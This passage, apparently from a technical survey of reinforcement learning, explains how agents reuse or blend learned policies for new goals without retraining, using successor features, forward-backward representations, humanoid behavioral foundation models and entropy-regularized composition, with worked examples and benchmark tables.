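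In Minecart, where a cart collects two kinds of ore and uses fuel, OKB came close to optimal performance with two or three policies. In another test, a robot arm had to move a block, and the features were the block's distances to two, four, six or eight target locations. OKB's advantage over SFOLS grew with the number of targets. Both methods learned from the same amount of experience, and OKB used half of it to train the player.

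The same library can serve some goals outside the feature span if the best behavior consists of switching between policies in the covering set. Other goals can't be achieved even with the whole covering set. Alegre and colleagues give an example in which no choice of weights makes the right action look best.

### When another policy is worth storing

Each stored policy uses memory and makes decisions slower. In the five-state world, a policy needs ten numbers, two for each of the five moves, and adding a third policy raises the number of multiplications for a decision at S from 12 to 18. The extra memory and time matter more with neural networks, because the agent has to compute every policy's successor features at each step. Barreto and colleagues' 2018 agent reduced the work by processing each image once and passing the result to a small separate network for each policy. In 2025, Alegre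 and colleagues used a single network for all policies, with the weight vector as an input. The agents in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) do the same.

An overseer can also delete policies, but has to decide which guarantee to preserve. Zahavy, Barreto and their co-authors show that the worst-case return stays the same if the agent keeps only the policies that are tied for best on the worst goal. In the five-state world with nonnegative weights, the policy for C earns 0.675 on every goal, so keeping it alone preserves the worst-case return. But an agent that followed it would earn 0.675 on the food goal instead of 1. GPI avoids this loss at S because A is one step away, but it may not do so in a larger environment.

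When a new goal arrives, the overseer can use Nemecek and Parr's test, which compares the upper limit on the return for that goal with the best return from a stored policy. Suppose the agent has policies for A, B and C from the first three SFOLS runs, and the overseer tolerates a 10% gap. For the goal (0.6, 0.4), the upper limit is 0.74 and the best stored return is 0.675. The gap is 9.6%, so the stored policies are good enough. For (0.675, 0.325), the gap is 17%, so the overseer would train a new policy, but it would be no better than the stored ones.

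Nemecek and Parr's grid experiment suggests that such runs are common when the threshold is strict. Most of the improvement in the stored policies' returns came from lowering the threshold to about 20%. Below that, additional policies mainly lowered the upper limit, so they did more to prove that the library was good than to improve it. An overseer who needs good performance but no proof could therefore stop adding policies earlier, though the right threshold will differ between environments.

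## Training one agent for goals nobody has listed

A library holds policies only for goals that somebody chose to train on. A single network can instead take any goal as an input and return a policy for it. The network must cover infinitely many goals with a fixed number of parameters, so for most goals the agent relies on what the network learned from other goals.

### Separating the policy from the task

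In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed universal value function approximators, networks that estimate Q(s, a, w), the best return available after taking action a in state s when the goal is w. In such a network, w determines both the reward and the policy the agent follows afterwards. The network therefore cannot estimate the return that one goal's policy would get under another goal's reward, which is the estimate GPI needs.

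Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, split the input in two. Their network takes a policy vector z and returns ψ(s, a, z), the successor features of the policy that is optimal for goal z. The task vector w enters only afterwards:

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

This separation makes training more efficient because one recorded move can train the policy for any z. The error that trains ψ(s, a, z) depends on features and not on w. Steps the agent takes toward food, for example, can also teach the network what a policy for water would collect. Borsa and colleagues drew random values of z near each training goal, so the network learned about policies that the agent never carried out.

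The separation also gives the agent a choice when a new goal w arrives. It can apply GPI to any set of policy vectors:

- With z = w alone, it follows the network's own policy for the new goal.
- With the training goals as candidates, it does what an agent with a library does.
- With both, it takes the highest value from either source.

In the five-state world, suppose the network has trained only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new goal is (½, ½). GPI over the two training goals enters A or B and loses 0.175, as before. The policy for z = (½, ½) would go through M to C, and its successor features for the move from S to M are (0.675, 0.675). But the network, which has never trained on this z, may return features halfway between the food policy's (0.81, 0) and the water policy's (0, 0.81). The agent would then value the move at 0.405 and stay out of the corridor. The interpolation fails because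 the best policy changes abruptly when the weight on food passes 0.325 and 0.675. Training on random vectors between the two goals solves this, as long as the data include the move from M to C.

The distance bound reflects the same trade-off. Choosing z = w makes its distance term zero but may make its error term large.

Borsa and colleagues first tested the idea on a task in which a traveler can go straight to the best coffee or the best food in town, or take a small penalty to look for places that offer both. The agent trained on two goals, coffee alone and food alone, with random policy vectors, and soon came close to optimal on about 50 mixtures of the two. GPI with exact successor features for only the two single-goal policies was suboptimal on most of these mixtures.

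The second test reused the three-dimensional room and four base tasks from Barreto and colleagues' 2018 experiments. The separated network did considerably better than ordinary universal value functions on new goals. But adding z = w to the training goals sometimes lowered the score, especially when some objects carried negative rewards. Borsa and colleagues think the likely cause was errors in the successor features for the new z. When they drew policy vectors from a wider region during training, the network's own policy for the new goal did almost as well as GPI over the training goals.

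### Learning the features together with the policies

This kind of agent still needs a source of features, a dependence that *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls "the curse of φ". The new reward has to lie in the span of the features, and if a separate process learns the features, nothing ensures that they suit the predictions the agent makes with them.

Forward-backward representations remove the separate step. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, start from the successor measure, which extends Dayan's table N to continuous spaces. N(s, a, x) is the entry for arrivals in x after action a in state s, under the policy for z. The method approximates this with two learned functions:

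N(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x) · ρ(x)

Here ρ(x) is the share of x in the training data. The forward function F describes where the agent will go, and the backward function B (unrelated to room B) describes how a state can be reached. Each returns a vector of d numbers.

The method defines the policy for z as the one that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When the overseer supplies a reward R, the agent computes a vector for it by averaging reward times B over the data:

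z = average of R(x) · B(x)

If the approximation is exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any reward. The proof is short:

1. The value of an action is the sum over all x of N(s, a, x) · R(x).
2. Replacing N with its factors turns this into F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(x)B(x)R(x). The sum is the average of reward times B, which is z itself.
3. The action values of the policy for this z are therefore F(s, a, z) · z, and the policy already takes the action with the highest value in every state.
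4. Policy improvement cannot change such a policy, so it is optimal.

No weights on food and water can express the earlier goal that makes rooms A, B and C worth 1, 0 and 2, but z can. Suppose that the function B returns (1, 0, 0) for room A, (0, 1, 0) for room B, (0, 0, 1) for room C and zeros for S and M, and that each state makes up a fifth of the data. Then z is (0.2, 0, 0.4). Under the policy for this z, F is (5, 0, 0) for the move from S to A and (0, 0, 4.5) for the move from S to M. The two moves are worth 1 and 1.8, so the agent goes through M to C.

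To learn F and B, the program repeatedly draws a random z, a recorded move from s to s₁ by action a, and an unrelated recorded state x. It then adjusts both functions to reduce

( F(s, a, z) · B(x) − γF̄(s₁, a₁, z) · B̄(x) )² − 2F(s, a, z) · B(s₁)

where a₁ is the action that the policy for z takes in s₁, and the bars mark slowly updated copies. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) explains what each part does. The squared part makes predictions for neighboring states consistent, and the last part ties them to the states that the agent actually enters. Setting F and B to zero would make the first part vanish but would not minimize the whole, which rules out the simplest form of representation collapse. Training uses no rewards, and nobody has to list any goals, because the random vectors take their place.

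Averaging is simple, but it requires samples from the distribution used to train F and B. Suppose the labelled samples contain 45 arrivals in A, 45 in B and 10 in C. Then z is (0.45, 0, 0.2), and the agent values the move to A at 2.25 and the move to M at 0.9, so it enters A, the wrong room. Regression would avoid this error because it corrects for how often each state occurs.

Even with the right samples, the method has the same limits as least squares. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, showed that F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B. The average of reward times B is exactly the least-squares weight vector for those features, so a reward outside their span can still lead to the misrankings that BLS is meant to correct.

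For a single target state, z is B at that state. Touati and Ollivier also subtracted multiples of B for forbidden states, and added B for two targets to send the agent to the nearer one. Given the combined vector, the network returns a policy for the combined goal. This differs from adding the action values for each target, because their sum does not give the best values for reaching the nearer one.

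### How close the agents come to task-specific training

In their first tests, Touati and Ollivier compared the method with networks trained specifically to reach goals. With enough dimensions, it matched them on a simulated robot arm and in a version of *Ms. Pacman* with 148 target locations, where the agent also had to avoid monsters. In a small maze, an agent using 25 dimensions often stopped next to its target because the approximation blurred nearby states.

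Touati, Rapin and Ollivier ran the first broad benchmark, using 13 tasks and recordings from several exploration methods. They compared each pretrained agent with one trained by TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous movements, on the same recordings with the task's rewards attached. With good recordings, the forward-backward agent reached 85% of TD3's performance. They also tested successor features with ten ways of obtaining the underlying features. Laplacian features did well, but most others gave inconsistent results.

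Humanoid bodies are much harder to control. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated human body through 69 action values. Its training added two things to the forward-backward method. The agent collected its own experience, totaling 30 million steps, and a second network rewarded it for moving like the people in 29 hours of motion-capture recordings.

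That second network, a discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded motion from the agent's. It also receives z, so it compares each policy with a particular recording rather than with human movement in general. The vector for a recording is the average of B over its states, and the overseer can ask the agent to imitate a new motion by computing its vector the same way.

The table compares two sizes of the model with agents trained separately on each reward, pose or motion.

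| Test | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 rewards | 151.7 | 179.9 | 249.7 |
| Success at reaching 50 poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Success at following unseen motions | 83% | 84% | 94% |

On rewards, the smaller model reached 61% of task-specific performance and the larger one 72%. The comparison slightly favors the task-specific agents on rewards and poses, because their scores are the best of five runs, while the smaller model's are averages over five. A planner that used the true simulator averaged 178.5 on rewards, about the same as the larger model. It took at least 30 minutes per episode, whereas the smaller model took about 12 seconds, mostly spent labelling stored states and computing z.

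Return does not measure everything an overseer may care about. Fifty people watched clips of the pretrained model and the TD3 agents. They judged that the two solved the reward tasks about equally often, although TD3 earned more reward. They found the pretrained model more natural in 83% of cases and TD3 more natural in 4%. Many of the rewards did not specify a style of movement, so training TD3 on them did not favor humanlike movement.

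*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to predict learned encodings of future states instead of visits. One network encodes the current state for control, and another encodes what goals can refer to. In a robot moving through a building, for example, the first might represent joint positions and the second the layout of the rooms. On 65 tasks, TD-JEPA matched or outperformed other pretrained agents, especially when its only input was images. The policies it produced without further training performed worse than policies trained on a task's own reward, starting from the learned encodings.

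The ranking of these methods is unsettled. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, noted that earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so they reimplemented all the methods with shared settings where possible. The table shows some of their scores, with average returns for the three bodies and success rates in percent for the other tasks. One-step FB is their own method.

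| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step FB | TD-JEPA | HILP | ICVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 316 | 393 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 185 | 116 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 461 | 352 | 546 |
| Large ant maze | 25 | 30 | 14 | 34 | 23 |
| Single cube | 2 | 3 | 8 | 30 | 13 |
| Single cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 | 8 | – |

No method is best on every task, and several that control a quadruped well can hardly move a cube. Scores also depend heavily on the implementation and the choice of tasks. Forward-backward features averaged 40.8% on OGBench in Tu and colleagues' tests, but about 12% over the four OGBench domains that Zheng and colleagues tested without images. The main comparison includes no agents trained specifically for each task, so it ranks the pretrained methods but doesn't measure how much performance they lose by being general.

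One-step FB addresses a circularity in the original method. F has to predict where each policy goes, but the policies depend on F, so F's target keeps changing during training. Zheng and colleagues proved that the standard convergence argument does not apply to the original method, and whether it converges is still unknown. In a world with three states and three actions, the original method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. One-step FB learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for whatever goal it is given. Its errors in the small world were about 100,000 times smaller, and its average performance on the benchmarks was 24% higher.

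A single improvement is sometimes enough. Suppose the data in the five-state world come from an agent that moves at random. For the goal (½, ½), going from S to M and then moving at random is worth about 0.55, more than the 0.5 for entering A or B, so the one-step agent finds the route to C that GPI missed. But when only food counts, the one-step agent enters C from M and earns 0.75, although going back to A would earn 0.9. It values turning back at only 0.46 because the random policy often fails to enter A from S.

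### On physical robots

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of agent to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. They started from the method behind Meta Motivo and trained in simulation with 40 long motion recordings. To prepare the policy for the real robot, they varied masses, friction and sensor noise, and gave it a history of recent observations instead of the simulator's full state. They also penalized movements that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

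On the physical robot, a single model followed dances and walking styles, moved into requested poses, and sat, crouched or walked at a requested speed. When the team added a reward for raised arms to one for walking backward, the robot did both. It also recovered from kicks and pushes and returned to its pose. These demonstrations are qualitative, so they show that retargeting can work on hardware but not how often it does.

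In simulation, the model for the real robot was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards than an idealized version that had full state information and a fixed simulator. These differences measure the performance lost in preparing for hardware, not the gap to a controller trained for one task, because the idealized version was also a general-purpose agent.

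Rewards were also less reliable than poses or motions. The agent computes z from a random sample of stored states, so the same reward can produce a different vector, and different behavior, each time. For one of the two example rewards, a few of the vectors led to very poor performance. On the robot, a reward about raising the arms produced several distinct ways of raising them, depending on the sample. An overseer can reduce this risk by computing a few vectors, testing them in simulation and storing the best one.

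A simpler design works when the operator only wants to adjust trade-offs between known objectives. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, trained a policy that receives a reference motion and seven reward weights. Six cover the accuracy of different aspects of the movement, such as the upper body, the feet and velocities, and the seventh covers smoothness. Each training episode used random nonnegative weights that added up to 1, so the policy learned to respond to the whole range. The same weights w define the reward and serve as input to the policy, as in a universal value function. The operator cannot request anything outside the seven objectives, but each weight has a clear meaning.

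The team used this to correct problems that appeared only on hardware. A two-legged robot with 20 joints jittered much more during a dance than it did in simulation, and raising the smoothness weight reduced the jitter. No constant weights worked well enough for a double pirouette, because the robot needed a high weight on velocity at the start to build up its spin and a higher weight on smoothness at the end to come out of it. Finding these settings took about a day of experiments on the robot, while training the policy had taken about five days. With a fixed-weight controller, every new setting would have required retraining.

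AMOR, too, gives up some performance for this flexibility. It learned more slowly and reached a lower total reward than a policy trained only for the same fixed weights. The developers expect longer training to narrow the gap.

The operator can also let a second policy choose the weights moment by moment, much like the player in the option keyboard. On a simulated humanoid, this reduced the average error in joint angles from 10.0 degrees with equal weights to 9.6 degrees. A person can still inspect or edit the weights.

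### Where training falls short

A network that accepts any vector z may still produce only a few kinds of behavior. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that when the data cover the environment badly, forward-backward models tend to collapse to a few policies and perform poorly on useful tasks. For example, if the recordings never show a move from M to C, the agent has no evidence that the corridor leads anywhere, and changing z does not add that evidence.

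Large amounts of data do not necessarily prevent the problem. Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a forward-backward agent only on recorded data, using all 30 million steps their full method had collected. It did substantially worse than the full method, which could try out its own policies and learn from the results. The full method also chose its training vectors more selectively: some came from motion recordings, some came from states the agent had visited, and the rest were random. This concentrated the network's capacity on goals people might plausibly set.

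The number of dimensions sets another limit. Zheng and colleagues proved that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is infinitely many in a continuous environment. With fewer dimensions, the predicted values can be wrong by any amount for some rewards.

In the three-dimensional example above, B is zero for S, so a reward of 1 for each arrival in S gives z = 0, and the agent assigns every action a value of 0. It could have earned about 4.7 by walking back and forth between S and M. If the overseer multiplies the reward by 100, z is still 0 and the loss is 100 times larger.

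This theorem covers every possible reward, but most overseers care about far fewer. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation in *Ms. Pacman*. They expect the method to capture broad, long-range patterns first and lose fine detail, which suits a goal such as "go to that side of the building" better than "stop exactly here". If the designer knows that future rewards will depend only on certain quantities, such as the agent's position, B can take only those as input. The dimensions then encode distinctions that matter, and the reward can still be any function of position, not just a weighted sum. However, no later choice of z can specify a reward that depends on anything left out of B's input.

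Training on human motion narrows the range of goals in a different way. Meta Motivo's policies maximize F(s, a, z) · z plus a fixed multiple of a score for resembling the recordings. The overseer controls only the first term. The second term supplies a sensible style of movement when the goal doesn't specify one, but it conflicts with goals that call for movement unlike the recordings. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that their model did poorly on movements on the ground, and that falling and standing sometimes looked unnatural.

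BFM-Zero has a third part, penalties that protect the robot, which apply whatever z the overseer chooses. The range of movements it can produce also depends on the recordings, though it can do more than copy them. In simulation, it followed 175 motions from another collection about as accurately as motions from its own, but its average error on poses was higher for the other collection (1.47) than for its own (1.10). Li and colleagues caution that the other collection's poses may have been harder. An overseer who wants movements far from anything in the recordings would probably have to add suitable examples or reduce the weight on resemblance, and either change requires retraining the agent.

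## Blending policies by entropy-regularized composition

A network that accepts any goal has to train on a very wide range of goals. An agent needs less training if it learns one policy per objective and blends the policies when the overseer wants several objectives at once. GPI chooses the action with the highest value under any stored policy. Another method averages the action values that each policy learned for its own task, which works better when the policies keep some randomness in their choices.

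### Policies that keep some randomness

Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the task reward. The measure of randomness is the entropy of the policy in a state, H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. The agent maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ₊₁ + αH(sₜ) ) ]

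The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. As α approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one.

The best action values for this objective, called soft action values, obey a variant of the usual Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γV(s′) ],  V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

The sum runs over the actions available in s. V(s) is a smoothed maximum of the action values, slightly above the highest one when α is small. The best policy, known as a Boltzmann policy, chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a) / α). Actions with higher values are more likely, and actions with equal values are equally likely.

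In the five-state world with food as the goal and α = 0.1, the soft values at S are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.84 for M. The agent goes to A 83% of the time, to M 17% of the time and almost never to B. M's value is slightly above the ordinary 0.81 because it includes bonuses for later randomness.

### Averaging values multiplies policies

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, proposed blending such policies by averaging their soft action values. This is Q-averaging. For two tasks with values Q₁ and Q₂, the blended policy is proportional to

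exp( (Q₁ + Q₂) / 2α ) = exp(Q₁ / α)^½ · exp(Q₂ / α)^½

Each factor on the right is proportional to the square root of one policy's probability. Averaging the values therefore multiplies the policies, and an action remains likely only if it has a reasonable probability under both. The same rule can combine language models, whose actions are words.

At S, the food policy almost never goes to B and the water policy almost never goes to A, but each goes to M 17% of the time. Their blend goes to M 94% of the time. This is the right first move for the goal (½, ½), and GPI did not choose it in the same world.

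The next move is wrong. Both policies prefer to turn back at M, so the blend usually turns back too. The problem is clearest when the temperature approaches zero and the agent always takes the action with the highest value:

| Move | Food value | Water value | Average | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S to B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S to M | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.675 |
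| M to C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| M to S | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6075 |

At S the average is higher for moving to M, by 0.81 to 0.5. At M it is higher for going back, by 0.9 to 0.75. The agent walks between the two forever and earns nothing, while GPI earns 0.5 and the best policy earns 0.675. The average is too high because the food value is calculated as if the agent will go on to A and the water value as if it will go on to B, and it can't do both in one episode. Some later papers call the method compositional optimism for this reason.

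### How far off the average can be

Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the average never underestimates the best value for the combined task, and that the overestimate is at most U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = γ E[ ½αD(s′) + max over a′ of U(s′, a′) ]

D(s) = −2 log Σ √( π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s) )

D is the Rényi divergence of order ½, a measure of disagreement between the two policies. It is zero if they choose actions with the same probabilities and infinite if they have no action in common. (The paper's statement of the theorem leaves out the factor ½, but its proof includes it.) U has the form of an action value with disagreement in place of reward, so it is the total disagreement an agent would meet if it acted to maximize it.

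A second theorem limits the loss L from following the blended policy:

L(s, a) = γ E[ U(s′, a′) + L(s′, a′) ]

where the blended policy chooses a′. The loss is small if the two policies agree in the states that the blend visits. Policies with more randomness overlap more, which is why Haarnoja and colleagues expected them to combine better than deterministic ones.

The guarantee is loose, as they acknowledge. In the zero-temperature example, U is 0.81 for the move from S to M, so the theorem places the move's value between 0 and 0.81. The bound on the loss is about 7.7, while the actual loss is 0.675.

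### Pushing a cylinder and stacking blocks

The first test used a simulated arm that pushed a cylinder across a table. One policy learned to push it to a given horizontal position, at any vertical position, and another learned to push it to the bottom, at any horizontal position. A blend of the two had to push it to the point where these two target lines cross. The task suits entropy regularization because a policy with a randomness bonus learns to cover its whole target line, whereas a deterministic policy may settle on one spot far from the intersection.

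The table gives the average final distance from the target for a policy trained directly on the combined task and for a blend. DDPG and NAF are standard methods without an entropy bonus.

| Target | Soft Q-learning: direct | Blend | DDPG: direct | Blend | NAF: direct | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
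| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Blending with soft Q-learning, the entropy-regularized method, caused no measurable loss in performance on any target. DDPG did about as well, although its policies are deterministic and the theorems do not cover it. The task may be too easy to reveal a difference between the two methods.

The second test used a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. The robot learned to stack Lego blocks in under two hours and then succeeded in all 20 trials. The team trained another policy to avoid an obstacle, placed the obstacle in the way and ran each policy and their blend ten times. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and still stacked the blocks in three trials. The blend avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten.

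With ten successes in ten trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence. The two skills were also easy to reconcile, because the avoidance task rewarded moving toward the target block as well as avoiding the obstacle.

With continuous movements, the agent can't list every action and compare the values, so Haarnoja and colleagues trained a new network to draw actions from each blend. The training needed no new experience and very little time, but because it was still learning, this was not quite retargeting in the strict sense.

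### Why "or" can be exact and "and" cannot

Another way of combining tasks is exact. *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (Todorov, 2009) studies problems in which the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, with a penalty for departing from what would happen without control. If v is the lowest expected cost from a state, then z = exp(−v) obeys a linear equation. Weighted sums of solutions to a linear equation are also solutions, so when several tasks differ only in their final costs, a weighted sum of their z functions is the exact solution to another task. The controllers combine too, with weights that favor tasks with a low expected cost from the current state. In a simulation of a two-jointed arm, a controller built from two targets went to one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if the arm was pushed on the way.

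van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carried this over to entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. The tasks must have deterministic dynamics, no discounting, and rewards that differ only in the states that end the episode. For weights wₖ that are nonnegative and add up to 1, if the new final reward is α log Σ wₖ exp(rₖ / α), the new action values are exactly

Q = α log Σ wₖ exp( Qₖ / α )

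As the temperature approaches zero, both expressions become maxima. The new task's final reward is then the larger of the old final rewards, so the task means "do X or Y". The weights have no effect in this limit, so an overseer who wants to favor one goal over another must accept some randomness in the agent's behavior.

This solves a problem from the section on weight vectors, where no w could express that either food or water would be enough. The rewards for "either" are 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.75 for C. Taking the larger of the food and water values gives 1, 1 and 0.81 at S, and 0.75 and 0.9 at M, and all five are correct. Discounting causes no error here because the temperature is zero and each episode has at most one reward.

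The result would not hold if moves had random outcomes. Suppose a move leads to A or B with equal probability. Its value is 0.5 for food and 0.5 for water, so the maximum is 0.5. But its value for "food or water" is 1, because either outcome satisfies that goal.

Averaging rewards, which is the usual way to ask for X and Y, does not have this linear structure. Let Zₖ = exp(Qₖ / α). The value of a state depends on the sum of Zₖ over its actions, and averaging two tasks' values turns each term into √(Z₁Z₂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

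Σ √(Z₁Z₂) ≤ √( ΣZ₁ · ΣZ₂ )

The two sides are equal only if the policies are the same. The right side corresponds to averaging the values of the two states, and the left side corresponds to what an agent with a single policy can get. The logarithm of the ratio of the two sides is half the Rényi divergence, which is how the divergence enters Haarnoja and colleagues' bound.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tried both combinations in a video game with squares and circles in three colors. When they took the maximum of the values from networks trained on "collect a purple object" and "collect a blue object", the agent took the shortest path to either. To make the agent collect the blue square, they averaged the values for "blue" and "square". This agent usually did well but behaved poorly near beige squares, which match the goal in shape but not color.

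*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, by Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, shows how agents can solve tasks combined with "and", "or" and "not" without further learning. The agents must first learn a value function that also depends on which goal they reach, and the method applies only to tasks whose dynamics meet certain restrictions.

### Limits for other combinations

If exact composition isn't possible, an overseer can still use the values from the old tasks to bound those of the new one. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) proved such bounds for a broad class of combinations. The bounds hold with or without entropy regularization, even when the dynamics are random.

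| New reward for each move | Limit on the new action value |
|---|---|
| The larger of the old rewards ("or") | At least the largest old value |
| The smaller of the old rewards ("and") | At most the smallest old value |
| The old reward with its sign reversed ("not") | At least minus the old value |
| A weighted average, with weights that add up to 1 | At most the weighted average of the old values |

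These limits require no training, but the limit on the other side requires learning the value function of an additional task, whose reward measures how badly the combination fails at each step. The theorems also limit the loss from acting on the combined values. Redefining "and" as the smaller reward doesn't stop the agent from looping in the five-state world, because the smaller values are still 0.81 for going to M and 0.9 for turning back.

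Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, found a way to get both limits from any estimate of the values, without learning an additional function. At zero temperature, let V(s) be the highest estimated action value in s, and let

Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] − V(s)

The best value of an action then lies between

r(s, a) + γ( E[ V(s′) ] + min Δ / (1 − γ) )  and  r(s, a) + γ( E[ V(s′) ] + max Δ / (1 − γ) )

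For the averaged values in the example, the maximum of Δ is 0. The upper limit for going from M to S is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is less than the 0.75 for entering C. An agent that lowered its estimate to this limit would enter C and earn the full 0.675 from S. The lower limits are useless here, since the one for going from S to M is −1.98.

To apply the upper limit, the agent must know or sample the next state for each action and know the largest Δ anywhere in the environment. In practice, Adamczyk and colleagues used the largest Δ in a batch of recorded moves instead, so the limit is no longer guaranteed. Both papers used their limits to speed up learning on a new task, so neither tested them as a correction for an agent that cannot learn further. The second also extended van Niekerk and colleagues' exact rule to nonnegative weights that do not add up to 1, but left open whether the rule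 can cover random dynamics.

### GPI with an entropy bonus

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, brought GPI into the same setting so that they could compare it with averaging. They added the discounted entropy bonus to every component of the successor features. The weights add up to 1, so multiplying by w counts the bonus once. The agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

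exp( maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) / α )

where Qᵢ is the value of the i-th stored policy on the new task. The familiar guarantee carries over: the agent does at least as well as every stored policy, now counting both reward and entropy. The proof follows the same steps as for ordinary GPI. At each step, the new rule comes out ahead of a stored policy by α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, another measure of disagreement that is never negative.

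GPI and averaging therefore err in opposite directions: GPI acts on values that are too low, and averaging on values that are too high.

### Correcting the average

Haarnoja and colleagues had asked whether some correction could remove the bias from the averaged values. Hunt and colleagues found an exact one, which they call divergence correction. For the reward br₁ + (1 − b)r₂, with b between 0 and 1, the best soft action values are

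Q(s, a) = bQ₁(s, a) + (1 − b)Q₂(s, a) − K(s, a)

and the correction K solves the fixed-point equation

K(s, a) = −αγ E[ log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp( −K(s′, a′) / α ) ]

where the sum runs over the next actions a′. To derive it, they started from the averaged values and applied the soft Bellman equation for the new reward again and again. Each round subtracts the disagreement one step further ahead. Because these updates converge to the best values from any starting point, the result is optimal if the program knows every quantity exactly. The equation resembles the one for U, but U assumes that the agent always heads for the most disagreement, while K allows it to look for actions that both policies can accept.

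At zero temperature the equation becomes simple enough to solve by hand. Call the sacrifice of an action the amount by which it falls short of a policy's own best action, averaged over the two policies. Then K(s, a) is γ times the smallest value, over the next actions, of the sacrifice plus K. In the five-state world:

- At M, entering C has a sacrifice of 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, and turning back has none.
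- At S, going to M has a sacrifice of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Entering A costs the food policy nothing and the water policy 1, so its sacrifice is 0.5, and the same goes for B.

Starting with no correction, the calculation settles after three rounds.

| Round | K, S to M | K, M to S | Corrected value, S to M | Corrected value, M to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
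| 2 | 0.135 | 0.171 | 0.675 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.135 | 0.2925 | 0.675 | 0.6075 |

Moves into the rooms need no correction because the episode ends there. With the final corrections of 0.135 and 0.2925, the agent goes to M, enters C and earns 0.675. It would have done the same after the first round, when the value of turning back dropped below 0.75.

The comparison changes with the temperature. The next table gives the discounted task reward from S for the goal (½, ½), without the entropy bonus.

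| Method | Temperature near 0 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 0.36 |
| GPI | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Averaging with divergence correction | 0.675 | 0.60 |

Some randomness helps averaging because the agent eventually breaks out of its loop. It also helps GPI because the stored policies sometimes wander from M into C, which raises the value of going to M. The corrected agent loses some reward from this randomness, since the best policy for the entropy-regularized objective still gives poor moves some probability.

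### Where each method fails

Hunt and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of task in an 8 × 8 grid, each time weighting two rewards equally.

In the left-right task, one policy goes left for its reward and the other goes right. The best policy for the combined goal is to pick one side, as GPI does. Averaging cancels the two preferences, so the agent fails to commit to a direction.

In the left-up task, the agent can satisfy both policies by moving diagonally toward the top-left corner. Averaging finds this route almost everywhere. GPI does not find it consistently, because it values each move as if the agent would follow only one of the policies afterward.

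In the "tricky" task, each reward is worth 1 in its own part of one corner, and both are worth 0.75 in the opposite corner. These are the same rewards as in rooms A, B and C. The best response is to go to the shared corner, but both policies head for the other one. They agree until nearly the end of the route, so averaging them takes the agent close to the wrong corner before they diverge. GPI also does poorly. Divergence correction was optimal in all three tasks.

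They then built versions of the tricky task with continuous movement. To avoid training a new network for each blend, as Haarnoja and colleagues did, they drew candidate actions from several simple distributions and picked among them with weights based on exp(Q / α). This makes the switch true retargeting, provided the agent has learned K beforehand. They also tested a conditional network, which takes b as input and learns the values for every mixture directly, as a universal value function does. They report these results mainly as plots and sample paths.

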